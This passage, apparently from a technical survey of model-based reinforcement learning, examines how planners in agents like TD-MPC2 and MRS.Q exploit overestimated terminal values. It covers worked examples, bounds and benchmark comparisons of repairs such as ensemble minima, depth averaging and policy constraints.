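| 3 steps, $\gamma = 0.95$, accurate $\hat V$ | 3 | 5.99 | 0 | B | 5.99 |

Lowering $\gamma$ keeps the agent from pursuing the imaginary reward, but it also makes the agent miss plan B. Reducing $H$ while keeping $\hat V$ changes nothing if the agent learned $\hat V$ inside the faulty model, because the terminal value then includes the model's error. Reducing $H$ helps only if $\hat V$ comes from a better source, such as real experience of plan C.

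A shorter lookahead can also create a mistake. If the model predicts plan C's outcome correctly and only $\hat V$ is wrong, the 20-step planner chooses B and the 3-step planner chooses C. Jiang and colleagues' result therefore gives no general reason to expect a smaller $H$ to protect a planner with a learned terminal value.

The final score also matters in planners that rate a plan by how close its end is to a goal. *ProWorld* (2026) tested an image-based planner of this kind, which succeeded 66 percent of the time at a planning depth of 3, 78 percent at 5 and 60 percent at 20. Plans of depth 3 were too short for the score to distinguish real progress, and the simulations drifted at depth 20.

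*The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) traces a planner's failure on distant goals to the score it used, rather than to the long horizon. The planner succeeded 94 percent of the time for goals at an offset of 25, but only 26 percent of the time at an offset of 100. Replacing the score with a learned estimate of how reachable the goal was raised success to 98 percent at both offsets. With another trained model, whose predictions drifted further from real states, the learned estimate did worse than a simple measure of position, with a success rate of 34 percent compared with 70 percent.

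An agent can also combine several depths instead of choosing one. In *Blending MPC & Value Function Approximation for Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, Bhardwaj, Choudhury and Boots (2020) average the estimates from all depths up to $H$, with weights set by a parameter $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. Raising $\lambda$ shifts weight from the learned value function to long simulations. The researchers start with a high $\lambda$ and lower it as the value function improves. On simulated robots with deliberately wrong models, this performed about as well as MPC with the true dynamics.

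### A short horizon with a guessed value

Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, studied what happens when an agent lowers its discount factor and uses a guess to make up for the missing future. The guess, $h(s)$, is an estimate of the optimal value that the agent has before it starts learning. It might come from an engineer's formula or from recorded data. The agent then learns from real experience with a modified reward and discount factor:

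$$\tilde r = r + (1-\lambda)\,\gamma\, h(s'), \qquad \tilde\gamma = \lambda\gamma,$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $\gamma$ is now the true discount factor. This is equivalent to stopping after each step with probability $1-\lambda$ and receiving $h(s')$ for the rest. With $h = 0$ it is ordinary discount regularization, and with $\lambda = 1$ it is the original problem. During training, $\lambda$ rises toward 1, so the agent relies less and less on the guess.

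Cheng and colleagues illustrate the method with a row of ten states in which the best policy always moves right. The true discount factor is 0.9. With $\lambda = 0.5$ and a guess of zero, the agent learns a short-sighted policy. If it then uses that policy's true values as its guess, it still does not find the best policy at $\lambda = 0.5$. The values of a policy that moves at random work much better, even though the random policy earns less than the short-sighted one from the starting state. Its values rise and fall along the row as the optimal values do. A constant offset does no harm here either.

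Guesses that are too high and guesses that are too low do different kinds of harm. Let $\pi^*$ be the optimal policy, $\pi$ the agent's policy and $\tilde V^*$ the best achievable value in the modified problem. The loss that comes from solving the modified problem instead of the real one is at most

$$(1-\lambda)\gamma\left(\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\!\sum_{t\ge1}(\lambda\gamma)^{t-1}\big[V^*(s_t)-h(s_t)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\sum_{t\ge1}\gamma^{t-1}\big[h(s_t)-\tilde V^*(s_t)\big]\right).$$

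The limit includes underestimates along the optimal policy's path and overestimates along the agent's own path. This makes overestimates more dangerous, because the agent, like a planner, tends to head for states that the guess overrates. Overestimates are also summed over the longer horizon. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\lambda = 0.9$, a guess that is 1 too low all along the optimal path adds at most 0.9 to the limit, while one that exceeds $\tilde V^*$ by 1 all along the agent's path adds 9.9.

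The overestimation term cannot be positive if the guess is "improvable", which means that in every state some action satisfies

$$r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[h(s')] \ge h(s).$$

This condition means that the agent can always achieve at least the guessed value by acting well for one step and then receiving the guess for the next state. The exact value function of any policy meets the condition, and so does a guess of zero when rewards are never negative. The faulty values along plan C fail it at the twelfth step, where the guess is 15 but no action earns anything.

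Pessimistic methods for learning from recorded data can produce improvable guesses, because they lower the value of actions that the data do not support. The guess must also be reasonably high along the optimal path, so the data have to cover the states that a good policy visits. A guess of zero everywhere avoids overestimation, but it can leave the agent as short-sighted as the agent in the row of ten states.

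The route-finding method A* requires the opposite guarantee, that its estimates never make a state look worse than it is. Optimistic estimates are safe in A* because it keeps searching until it has found a complete route, which exposes any overly optimistic estimate that would change the answer. An agent lacks this check if it stops early and relies on the estimate.

Cheng and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots, with 30 training runs per setting. In a reaching task with sparse rewards, the agent learned much faster with an engineer's guess based on the distance to the target than with a standard algorithm, which struggled to learn at all. On four other robots, the guess came from a neural network that predicted the returns in recorded data. The agent generally learned faster with this guess too, but the gain was small on one robot, and the agent may have settled on a worse policy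 on another.

Lowering the discount factor with a guess of zero did not improve performance on those four robots, so the benefit depended on the information in the guess. On a hopping robot, the best $\lambda$ was about 0.95 and performance dropped above 0.98, which suggests that the shorter horizon also helped. The network's guesses came from ordinary regression without pessimism, so these results do not test the claim that pessimistic guesses are safer.

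## How planning and value learning keep overestimates alive

An agent that overrates a state should correct the error by visiting it. The planner heads for the state, the agent earns less than estimated, and training lowers the estimate. The agent in *Plan Online, Learn Offline* relies on this process to correct its deliberately inflated values. The process can break down in TD-MPC2 and similar agents because the planner chooses the actions that enter the training data, while the value network's targets depend on the policy network's actions.

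### An estimate that the agent never tests

TD-MPC2 computes each training target with the action its policy network would take in the next state. The agent normally took a different action there, the one its planner chose. Suppose that in some state the planner's action is worth 50 and the policy network's is worth 40, but the value network estimates the value of the policy network's action at 60.

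1. The planner simulates three steps, finds that the policy network's action leads to low rewards, and picks its own action. Only this action and its result enter the data.
2. For the step that led into this state, the target is the recorded reward plus 0.99 × 60. With an accurate estimate it would be the reward plus 0.99 × 40. The target is therefore 19.8 too high, and it raises the value of an action that the agent did take.
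3. Training moves the policy network toward actions with high estimated values, so it goes on favoring the overrated action.
4. A later plan that ends in this state gets a terminal value of 60, which draws the planner there. On arrival the agent plans again and takes a different action, so the estimate of 60 remains untested.

Without a planner, the agent would carry out the policy network's action, receive the low rewards and correct the estimate. With the three-step lookahead, the agent avoids that action, so the estimate stays uncorrected. Receding-horizon control makes the problem worse because most of a plan's score depends on the policy network's action at the end of the plan, which the agent never has to carry out.

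Small errors of this kind can build up. Let $E$ be the amount by which the network overrates recorded actions, and let $\delta$ be the additional amount by which it overrates the policy network's actions. If both are the same in every state, training settles where $E = \gamma(E + \delta)$, which gives

$$E = \frac{\gamma\,\delta}{1-\gamma}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, $E$ is 99 times $\delta$. If the agent can receive a reward of at most 1 per step, no true value exceeds 100, and an additional error of 1 makes every estimate for a recorded action 99 too high. Real errors are less uniform. Training a neural network on recorded actions also adjusts its estimates for similar actions, so the mismatch does little harm as long as the planner and the policy network choose similar actions.

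TD-MPC2 takes the lower of two value estimates as a precaution, but only when computing its training targets. Its planner uses the average of two, as *Beyond Policy Alignment* (2026) explains. Computing the targets with the planner's own actions would address the mismatch, but it would take too much computation, according to *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Henaff and colleagues, 2026), because each training update uses 256 samples and each would need its own search.

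Training the policy network to imitate the planner narrows the mismatch but can pass on the planner's mistakes. *Scaling World-Model Reinforcement Learning Through Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that overestimated values give bad action sequences too much weight in the search, and a policy network that imitates the result learns those bad actions. Evers adds that newly computed plans can contain actions on which the agent has never trained its model.

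### A world with six states

Lin and colleagues illustrate the missing correction with a world of six states, two of which end the episode. The agent knows the rewards along the way but has inaccurate values for the end states. In the following version, the best reward of 10 comes from their example and the other numbers are made up.

The agent correctly values one end state at 10, but it values the other at 12 when it is worth only 2. From the left starting state, the route to the overrated end state has a penalty of 5. From the right starting state, neither route has a penalty.

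| Start | Score of the good end | Score of the overrated end | Planner's choice | Real return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 10 | −5 + 12 = 7 | Good end | 10 |
| Right | 10 | 12 | Overrated end | 2 |

As long as episodes begin on the left, the planner chooses correctly and never visits the overrated end, so the estimate stays at 12. The error does harm the first time an episode begins on the right. An agent that headed for the highest estimated value would have visited the overrated end from the left, losing some reward but correcting the estimate immediately. It would then have chosen correctly when starting on the right.

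In the example, the planner also corrects its estimate after one bad episode, so planning only delays the correction. An overestimate lasts only if the agent keeps avoiding the overrated actions while its training targets keep using them. Lin and colleagues argue that this is common in larger tasks, where a poorly trained policy network tends toward low-reward regions that the planner may never enter.

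### Measured overestimates in TD-MPC2

Lin and colleagues measured the errors by running TD-MPC2's policy network alone for 100 episodes and comparing its average discounted return with the value network's estimate at the starting states. They averaged the results over three training runs.

| Task | Number of controls | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper-Stand (one-legged robot) | 4 | 15% |
| Dog-Trot | 36 | 231% |
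| Humanoid with hands, slide | 61 | 746% |
| Humanoid with hands, run | 61 | 2,159% |

An overestimate of 2,159 percent means the estimate was more than 22 times the real return. On the tasks with many controls, the error did not tend to disappear with further training.

Measuring the errors at starting states makes them easier to see, because temporal-difference learning passes errors backward and they accumulate at the start of an episode. The planner uses the value network throughout the episode, including at later states, where the errors may be smaller.

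The percentages also depend on how badly the policy network performs by itself. In separate training runs, *Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026) reports an average score of 136 for TD-MPC2 on the humanoid running task, but only 8 when the policy network acted without the planner. A value network that predicted the planner's return perfectly would therefore seem to overestimate the policy network's return by about 1,600 percent. This comparison is rough because the scores are undiscounted, but some of the 2,159 percent may reflect how much the planner outperforms the policy network. Lin and colleagues' figures show that the value network greatly overestimates the value of the policy it is supposed to evaluate, but they do not show how far the planner's actual returns fall short of its predictions.

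On the running task, the error grew almost linearly over two million training steps when the planning depth was 1. When the depth was 3, it grew faster at first and then slowed down.

### The widening gap between planner and policy network

Lin and colleagues argue that the mismatch reinforces itself. Errors in the value network make the planner and the policy network behave more differently, so the data cover fewer of the policy network's actions, which allows larger errors. They support this with a bound on $\delta_k$, the largest difference in return between the planner and the policy network after $k$ rounds of training. If $\varepsilon_k$ is the largest value error in that round, then

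$$\delta_k \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma^H}\left[(1+\gamma^H)\,\delta_{k-1} + \frac{2\gamma(1+\gamma^{H-1})}{1-\gamma}\,\varepsilon_{k-1} + \text{model and search error}\right].$$

With TD-MPC2's depth of 3 and a discount factor of 0.99, the bound multiplies the previous gap by 66 and the previous value error by about 13,200. Lin and colleagues call the bound "quite loose", yet they conclude from it that a relatively large gap should always be expected. That conclusion does not follow, because a fast-growing upper bound allows the gap to widen but does not show that it will.

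A companion theorem gives a lower limit. If two policies earn different returns, they must choose different actions in some state, with a total variation distance of at least

$$\frac{(1-\gamma)^2}{2R_{\max}}\,\big|J^{\pi'}-J^{\pi}\big|,$$

where $J^\pi$ is the return of policy $\pi$. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and rewards of at most 1, even the largest possible difference in return, 100, guarantees a distance of only 0.005. The theorems therefore say little about the size of the mismatch in a real agent.

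Measurements give better support. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapped Model Predictive Control*, found that TD-MPC2's policy network did about as well as its planner on a simple walking robot, but fell far behind on a humanoid and a robot dog, even though it learned from the planner's good data. Spieler and Behnke later measured the same gap on more tasks:

| Task | TD-MPC2 with its planner | Policy network alone |
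|---|---|---|
| Acrobot Swingup | 595 | 551 |
| Fish Swim | 786 | 645 |
| Dog Walk | 933 | 298 |
| Humanoid Walk | 899 | 142 |
| Humanoid with hands, slide | 237 | 14 |

Wang and colleagues also tracked the planner's estimated improvement over the policy network's proposals, calculated as the estimated value of the final plan minus the average estimated value of the proposals. On the humanoid and dog running tasks, this difference kept growing during training. Since both values are the agent's own estimates, part of the growth could be overestimation that the search found rather than real improvement.

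A large gap does not by itself mean the terminal value is too high. If the policy network is weak, an accurate estimate of its return is lower than what the planner could achieve from the same state. The agent can therefore overestimate that return and still underestimate what is possible.

### Adding search to an agent that worked without it

Chang and colleagues tested whether an accurate model is enough to make planning useful. They used MR.Q, an agent that learns to predict its next latent state much as TD-MPC2 does, but only to learn a better representation of states and actions. Its policy network chooses its actions directly. The researchers trained a version of MR.Q that chose its actions with TD-MPC2's planner, at the same depth of three steps, and a version of TD-MPC2 without its planner. In both cases, they measured how much search changed the final score.

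The test covered 12 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard set of simulated robot tasks with scores up to 1,000, and five from Gym, an older set with scores in the thousands. The following table shows some of the results, with prediction errors in units of $10^{-5}$.

| Task | MR.Q: prediction error | MR.Q: effect of search | TD-MPC2: prediction error | TD-MPC2: effect of search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
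| Humanoid Stand | 5.3 | −757 | 3.4 | +234 |
| Hopper Stand | 2.5 | −28 | 21.2 | +236 |
| Dog Run | 3.5 | −208 | 12.5 | +23 |
| Dog Stand | 8.6 | −238 | 4.4 | −349 |
| HalfCheetah (Gym) | 5.4 | −8,395 | 15.9 | +6,502 |
| Ant (Gym) | 4.8 | +166 | 11.5 | −1,901 |

Search lowered MR.Q's score on 16 of the 17 tasks, all except Ant, and raised TD-MPC2's on 12. Yet MR.Q had the lower prediction error on 13 tasks, and its estimates of a plan's total value, including the terminal value, were closer to the real return on 11. Differences in average accuracy therefore cannot explain why search helped one agent and hurt the other.

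These averages come from states and actions that the trained agents encounter, so they can miss rare, large errors that a planner's search would find.

Chang and colleagues then measured overestimation by comparing each agent's value estimates with the real return of the policy it acts with, which for an agent with search is the planner. This avoids the ambiguity in Lin and colleagues' measurements. For each agent they took 50 recorded states and actions, reset the simulator to each one and ran 100 episodes from there.

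Switching MR.Q to planned actions produced overestimates in nearly every task. The overestimate was smallest in Ant, the only task where search helped. TD-MPC2's overestimates were much lower overall, but they were high in Dog Stand and four of the Gym tasks, the five tasks where search lowered its score.

This pattern fits the view that overestimates make search harmful, but lower returns could also produce the overestimates. When the real return falls and the estimate stays the same, the estimate looks more inflated. If search harmed MR.Q for some unrelated reason and the value network was slow to adjust, the tasks with the largest losses would also show the largest overestimates. Chang and colleagues describe the relation as a correlation.

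Their wider benchmark results include an important exception, a set of tasks for a humanoid with hands. Adding search there raised MR.Q's average score from 308 to 381, with gains on 8 of 13 tasks. On the running task, where Lin and colleagues found TD-MPC2's largest overestimate, the score rose from 44 to 272. When a policy network performs this poorly by itself, a planner may improve on it despite large errors in the terminal value.

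### When the planner fails to find a good plan

Search can also fail when nothing is overestimated. Chang and colleagues describe a chain of states with a reward only at the end. One action moves the agent forward, and every other action leads to a dead end. The planner has a perfect model and a perfect value function. It draws $m$ random sequences of $n$ actions and picks the one with the highest score.

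A sequence scores above zero only if it consists entirely of the forward action. With $A$ possible actions, the chance that the planner draws at least one such sequence is

$$1-\left(1-\frac{1}{A^n}\right)^m.$$

For 10 actions and 1,000 sequences, this chance falls rapidly with lookahead depth:

| Lookahead depth | Chance of finding a good plan |
|---|---|
| 1 | almost 100% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 1% |
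| 10 | 0.00001% |

If the planner finds no good plan, every plan it tried scores zero and is worth zero. The agent misses the whole reward without having overestimated anything. This is search error, and a larger search reduces it. With a million sequences, the planner would almost certainly find a good three-step plan. Exploitation of errors, however, tends to get worse as the search grows.

The chain is much harder for a planner that samples plans at random than it would be for TD-MPC2, whose policy network proposes 24 plans at each decision. If that network chose the forward action 90 percent of the time, independently at each step, the chance that at least one of the 24 was a correct ten-step plan would be more than 99.9 percent. In the MR.Q experiments, the planner looked only three steps ahead and received plans from a capable policy network, so the failure in the chain probably explains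 little of the damage.

### Good actions that the agent underrates

An agent trained without a planner avoids the mismatch because its policy network gathers the data, but it may never learn the value of better actions. Spieler and Behnke examined this on Dog Run. They ran a strong policy network from BMPC, an agent by Wang and colleagues whose policy network learns by imitating the planner. They then used the value networks of three different agents to predict the policy's returns.

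A version of TD-MPC2 trained without its planner greatly underestimated returns and gave nearly the same value to good and bad episodes alike. The usual TD-MPC2, trained with its planner, also underestimated them, but its errors were much smaller, especially for episodes with lower returns. BMPC slightly overestimated returns and was quite accurate for the best episodes.

Some of the underestimation comes from how the values are defined. Each value estimates the return if the agent's own policy network takes over after the first action, so if that network is weak, a low value can be correct even for the first step of an excellent run. Giving good and bad episodes the same value is still a problem, because a planner needs to tell them apart. Spieler and Behnke conclude that the agent had not seen actions that lead to high returns. The usual TD-MPC2 had seen more of them because its planner's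 samples were varied.

Underestimates can also sustain themselves, because an agent avoids actions it rates too low and so gathers no evidence to correct the estimate. A planner helps by trying actions that the policy network would not choose, but this also leaves overestimates of the actions the network would choose unchecked.

Spieler and Behnke's results on Dog Run only partly agree with those of Lin and colleagues. Spieler and Behnke used the same kind of measurement and found that TD-MPC2 overestimated values early in training, by less than Lin and colleagues had reported, and was underestimating them by the end. They suggest that the mechanism may be more complex than systematic overestimation.

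### Evidence that the errors cause the losses

Value errors and poor performance tend to occur together. In trained BMPC agents on Dog Run, Spieler and Behnke found a rank correlation of −0.66 between an episode's absolute value error and its return when the agent used its sampling planner. The correlation was stronger, at −0.74, when the policy network acted alone and no planner could exploit the errors. Both can result from a stumble, for example, which may leave a robot in unfamiliar states where it earns little reward and the value network is inaccurate. Such correlations are therefore poor evidence that a planner chose a bad plan because of an overestimate.

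The MR.Q experiment is stronger evidence because Chang and colleagues changed only how the agent chose its actions, so search caused both the increase in overestimation and the drop in score. The experiment doesn't establish that the overestimates caused the drop.

To test that link, Chang and colleagues built a version of MR.Q with search that uses the lowest of ten value estimates in both training and planning. When they planned with the average but still trained with the lowest, normalized scores fell by 0.33 on Gym and 0.19 on the humanoid with hands. This is good evidence that the planner's terminal value affects the result. On the DeepMind Control Suite, the same change lowered scores by only 0.02. Using two value networks instead of ten lowered them by only 0.04, although adding plain search to MR.Q had lowered them by 0.19. Other changes in the new version, such as removing random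 noise from the agent's actions, may account for much of the recovery on those tasks.

TD-MPC2's policy network proposes plans and also supplies the actions for value targets. Wang and colleagues tested these two uses separately by training a second policy network to imitate the planner. Using the second network only to propose plans did not improve performance on Dog Run or Humanoid Run, and neither did using both networks for proposals. Performance improved when the second network also replaced the original in value learning.

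This result shows that the problem lies in value learning rather than in the quality of the proposals. It doesn't isolate the effect of overestimation, because the change has two effects. The targets now use actions closer to those in the data, which should reduce errors, and the value network estimates the return of a better policy, which makes even an error-free terminal value more useful. Lin and colleagues' result is ambiguous in the same way. When they kept the policy network close to the planner's past actions, overestimates shrank on all four tasks where they measured them, and the average score on the humanoid tasks more than doubled.

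A more direct test would leave a trained agent's networks unchanged and alter only how its planner treats doubtful values. Spieler and Behnke came close to this test by penalizing plans on which TD-MPC2's value networks disagreed. The average score on eight DeepMind Control tasks was 652 with the penalty and 657 without it. If overestimates were causing large losses on these tasks, the penalty did not prevent those losses, perhaps because networks trained on the same data and similar targets can all overestimate the same action's value.

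## Planning objectives that resist overestimated values

Spieler and Behnke's penalty left TD-MPC2's scores almost unchanged, but related changes have greatly improved other agents. Some alter how the planner scores a plan, so one overrated end state is less likely to determine the choice. Others keep the policy network and the planner close together, so training produces fewer overestimates. A change that works well on one set of tasks often has no effect on another, or makes results worse.

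### The lowest of ten value estimates

Chang and colleagues call their repaired agent MRS.Q. It adds TD-MPC2's planner to MR.Q, keeps the lookahead at three steps, and trains ten value networks instead of two. Apart from some details, the target for every network is

$$r + \gamma \min_{i=1,\dots,10} Q_i(s', \pi(s')),$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $\pi$ the policy network. The planner uses the same minimum as its terminal value.

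The networks tend to disagree most in states where they have little data, so the lowest estimate is slightly below the average in familiar states and far below it in unfamiliar ones. This is the optimizer's curse in reverse. With independent normal errors of standard deviation $\sigma$, the lowest estimate is on average $0.56\sigma$ too low with two networks, $1.16\sigma$ with five, $1.54\sigma$ with ten and $1.87\sigma$ with twenty. Using the lowest estimate therefore also undervalues good unfamiliar states. If a state is worth 12 and $\sigma$ is 4, the lowest of ten estimates averages 5.8.

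Chang and colleagues compared the agents after a million steps of experience. They divided the Gym scores by those of a standard algorithm and the other scores by 1,000.

| Agent | Gym | DeepMind Control | Humanoid without hands | Humanoid with hands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR.Q, no planner | 1.46 | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| MR.Q with planner | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| TD-MPC2 | 0.41 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.22 |
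| MRS.Q | 1.54 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.58 |

MRS.Q avoided most of the drop in performance that plain search caused in MR.Q, and its value estimates were much less inflated. Its improvement over MR.Q without a planner was large for the humanoid with hands but small on Gym, where the confidence intervals overlap. On DeepMind Control, MRS.Q scored slightly below MR.Q without a planner on average, but results varied by task. The score rose from 662 to 833 on Humanoid Walk and fell from 950 to 757 on Finger Turn Hard.

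The researchers then changed one part of MRS.Q at a time:

| Change to MRS.Q | Gym | DeepMind Control | Humanoid without hands | Humanoid with hands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two value networks | −0.63 | −0.04 | −0.18 | −0.40 |
| Five value networks | −0.37 | 0.00 | −0.02 | −0.13 |
| Twenty value networks | −0.05 | −0.03 | +0.03 | +0.03 |
| Average of the ten in planning | −0.33 | −0.02 | −0.04 | −0.19 |

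Increasing the number of networks from two to ten made a large difference outside DeepMind Control, but increasing it further to twenty made almost none. The Gym figure in the last row is probably too small, because the paper's scores for the five Gym tasks imply a loss of 0.72.

MRS.Q also differs from MR.Q in that it adds no random noise to its actions, normalizes its latent states as TD-MPC2 does, and gives more weight to predicting when an episode will end. Chang and colleagues therefore also tried the minimum of ten in TD-MPC2. The gain was 0.11 for the humanoid with hands and between 0.02 and 0.07 on the other three sets. The minimum thus helps in a second agent, but it accounts for only part of MRS.Q's lead over TD-MPC2.

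The planner takes up most of the computing time. On one Gym task, a million steps took 10 hours with MR.Q, 16 hours with MR.Q and ten value networks, 45 hours with TD-MPC2 and 53 hours with MRS.Q.

### Averaging over depths

A plan can win because of a single overrated state at its end. Evers, Meo and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient TDMPC*, reduce the influence of that state by scoring each plan several times. Their agent, EfficientTDMPC, cuts the plan off after one step, two steps and so on up to $H$, adds a terminal value at each cut, and averages the results:

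$$\frac{G_1+G_2+\cdots+G_H}{H}, \qquad\text{where}\quad G_h = r_0+\gamma r_1+\cdots+\gamma^{h-1}r_{h-1}+\gamma^h\hat V(s_h).$$

The value of the last state appears in only one of the $H$ estimates, so an error in it has $1/H$ of the effect it would have in the usual objective.

Suppose $H = 3$ and $\gamma = 0.9$. Plan B's last state has a true value of 8, but the value network estimates it at 13. All the other estimates are correct.

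| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Reward at each step | 1 | 0.8 |
| Estimated values of the three states | 10, 10, 10 | 8, 8, 13 |
| Score after one step | 10 | 8 |
| Score after two steps | 10 | 8 |
| Score after three steps | 10 | 11.6 |
| Average of the three scores | 10 | 9.2 |
| True return | 10 | 8 |

The usual objective uses only the three-step scores, so the planner chooses B. With the average, the planner chooses A, because the overestimate adds 1.2 to B's score instead of 3.6.

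But if the last state really is worth 13, B is the better plan and averaging rejects it. The shorter estimates assume that the policy network takes over after one or two steps, and it may not be able to reach that last state. Averaging favors plans that the policy network could continue well from any point, but it can miss a benefit that requires following the full plan. It also doesn't help if the value estimates are too high for every state along the way. With estimates of 13 for all three of B's states, B's average would be 12.1.

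Bhardwaj, Choudhury and Boots also blended scores from different simulation depths, but their weights shift from long simulations to the value function as their parameter $\lambda$ falls. EfficientTDMPC weights all depths equally throughout training. In this example, a blend could combine the three scores above with the value function's direct estimate of each plan's first action (10 for A and 8 for B). With geometric weights that give the full-depth score a weight of $\lambda^3$, the planner would still choose B for any $\lambda$ above about 0.82. A blend that relies mostly on long simulations is therefore still vulnerable to the error in the last state's value.

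The evidence for depth averaging alone is modest. EfficientTDMPC builds on BMPC, but plans six steps ahead instead of three when it acts and averages over all six depths. In Evers's thesis, a first analysis of four tasks found no clear gain from averaging alone. A later analysis, comparing the areas under the learning curves, found a small, barely significant gain. With all its changes together, EfficientTDMPC reached BMPC's final average score in 57 percent fewer steps of experience.

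### Averaging over several dynamics models

A planner can also exploit errors in the model that predicts where its actions lead. EfficientTDMPC trains four dynamics networks from different random starting points. It simulates every plan with each network and averages the resulting scores. If the four networks' errors are independent, the standard deviation of the average error is half that of a single network's error.

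The reward and value networks are trained on the states that all four dynamics networks predict, so they learn to compensate for several patterns of error instead of adapting to one. Evers and colleagues added only this ensemble to BMPC and tested it on five tasks. The area under the learning curve grew by 10 percent with two dynamics networks, 22 percent with four and 33 percent with eight, although an initial analysis in the thesis had found no clear effect.

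Evers's thesis also tested whether averaging reduces exploitation. On each of four tasks, Evers took a partly trained agent and planned from 512 recorded states with two planners. One used a single dynamics network and a single value network, and the other averaged over four dynamics networks and two value networks. Evers then scored each three-step plan with both planners' objectives and in the real simulator, and compared it with the policy network's action.

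The planner with single networks predicted a very large improvement over the policy network. In the simulator, its plans achieved far less than predicted and were often worse than the policy network's action. The averaging planner predicted a smaller improvement, which was closer to the simulator's results.

This is direct evidence of exploitation, because both planners used the same trained networks and started from the same states. But the simulator supplied only the first three steps, and the agent's own value networks estimated the value of everything after them. If those networks overrated a state that the plan reached in the simulator, the "real" score was also too high. The test is therefore better at detecting exploited model errors than exploited terminal values.

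### A penalty for disagreement

Averaging ignores how widely the estimates differ. Two plans with the same average get the same score, even if the networks agree about one and disagree strongly about the other. EfficientTDMPC can subtract a penalty for disagreement:

$$\text{score} = \bar Q - \beta\,\frac{\text{standard deviation of the estimates}}{\sqrt{N}},$$

where $\bar Q$ is the average of the $N$ estimates. Four dynamics networks and two value networks give eight estimates per plan. With the standard setting, $\beta = 10$, the penalty is about 3.5 standard deviations, more than twice the average effect of taking the lowest of ten independent estimates.

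The agent applies this penalty only when it prepares training targets for its policy network. BMPC and EfficientTDMPC store the planner's preferred actions with each recorded state and train the policy network to imitate them. These targets become outdated as the planner changes, so the agent regularly reruns the planner on old states. The agent never carries out the new actions, so it cannot learn from experience that it overrated them. The penalty steers the targets toward actions that the networks already predict consistently.

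Evers and colleagues tested the penalty on eight tasks. It helped on tasks where an episode can end early, such as when a robot falls over, but not on the others. One of the tasks where it did not help was a crawling task, one of four for the humanoid with hands, which never ends early. On the walking task for the same humanoid, every positive $\beta$ they tried was better than no penalty, and 10 was the best, while larger values lowered the score of a running dog in Evers's thesis. EfficientTDMPC therefore turns the penalty off for tasks that cannot end early. Evers and colleagues chose this rule from the results on these two benchmarks and have not tested it on others.

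Chang and colleagues' scores on individual Gym tasks follow the same pattern. HalfCheetah is the only one of the five tasks whose episodes never end early.

| Task | MRS.Q | With two value networks | With the average in planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 14,649 | 14,778 | 13,137 |
| Ant | 7,189 | 6,275 | 5,682 |
| Hopper | 3,248 | 1,538 | 1,899 |
| Humanoid | 10,526 | 4,425 | 2,730 |
| Walker2d | 5,699 | 1,028 | 1,251 |

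With less pessimism, HalfCheetah's score hardly changed, while Walker2d's dropped by about 80%. One likely reason is that the Walker2d robot loses all later rewards when it falls, so a single overrated plan can do a lot of damage. In a task that continues after a stumble, the robot can recover. Chang and colleagues also suggest that DeepMind Control has smoother rewards, which would make overestimates less harmful there.

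The two groups' results differ on whether the planner should be pessimistic when it acts. Removing the minimum from MRS.Q's planner clearly lowered scores on Gym and for the humanoid with hands. Applying the disagreement penalty in EfficientTDMPC's acting planner, as well as in the training targets, did not improve performance on four tasks for that humanoid. EfficientTDMPC already averages over networks and depths when it acts, which may leave less error for a penalty to correct.

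### Keeping the policy network and the planner close

Overestimates last longest for actions that the policy network favors and the planner avoids. Lin and colleagues reduce the gap with a constraint on the policy network. Their agent, TD-M(PC)², adds a third term to TD-MPC2's objective for this network, so that the policy $\pi$ maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[Q(s,a) - \alpha\log\pi(a|s) + c\,\log\mu(a|s)\big].$$

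Here $\mu(a|s)$ is the probability that the planner gave to action $a$ in state $s$, and $\alpha$ and $c$ weight randomness and the constraint, respectively. The policy network is now less likely to choose an overrated action if the planner was unlikely to take it. The change needs fewer than ten lines of code and no extra computation.

The constraint can trap an agent that has not yet learned anything useful, so Lin and colleagues switch it on only after the value estimates pass a threshold. They also tested a version whose policy network was trained only to imitate the planner's past actions, without using the value estimates. This version did nearly as well as the full method on two difficult tasks. On those tasks, avoiding unfamiliar actions therefore seems to have mattered more than using the value network to improve the policy.

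BOOM, a 2025 agent by Zhan and colleagues, also pulls the policy network toward the actions the agent took. Evers and colleagues point out that these actions become outdated as the planner improves. BMPC avoids this by refreshing its targets, but this means training on actions the agent has not tried.

Chang and colleagues object to the whole approach because the planner changes too quickly to be a good target for the policy network. They recorded the actions that the planner and the policy network chose every 1,000 training steps. Across a wide range of tasks, the planner's actions changed considerably more between checks than the policy network's did. Training the policy network to imitate the planner may therefore give it an unstable target, which could add noise to training.

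Their benchmark only partly supports this objection. The following table compares repairs to TD-MPC2, on the same scales as before. The second row shows TD-MPC2's scores plus the gains that Chang and colleagues measured.

| Agent | Gym | DeepMind Control | Humanoid without hands | Humanoid with hands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD-MPC2 | 0.41 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.22 |
| TD-MPC2 with the lowest of ten | 0.48 | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
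| TD-M(PC)² | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| BOOM | 0.61 | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.23 |
| BMPC | 0.54 | 0.86 | 0.40 | 0.38 |

MRS.Q scored higher than all of these agents on Gym and the humanoid with hands, but it builds on MR.Q, which was already far ahead on Gym without any planner. Among the agents based on TD-MPC2, TD-M(PC)² and BMPC beat the minimum of ten on Gym and the humanoid with hands. BMPC, which imitates its planner most directly, scored highest of any agent on DeepMind Control. Imitation did worst on the humanoid without hands, where BMPC fell well below plain TD-MPC2. The figure of 0.44 for TD-M(PC)² is doubtful, because the detailed results repeat TD-MPC2's numbers for five of the fourteen tasks.

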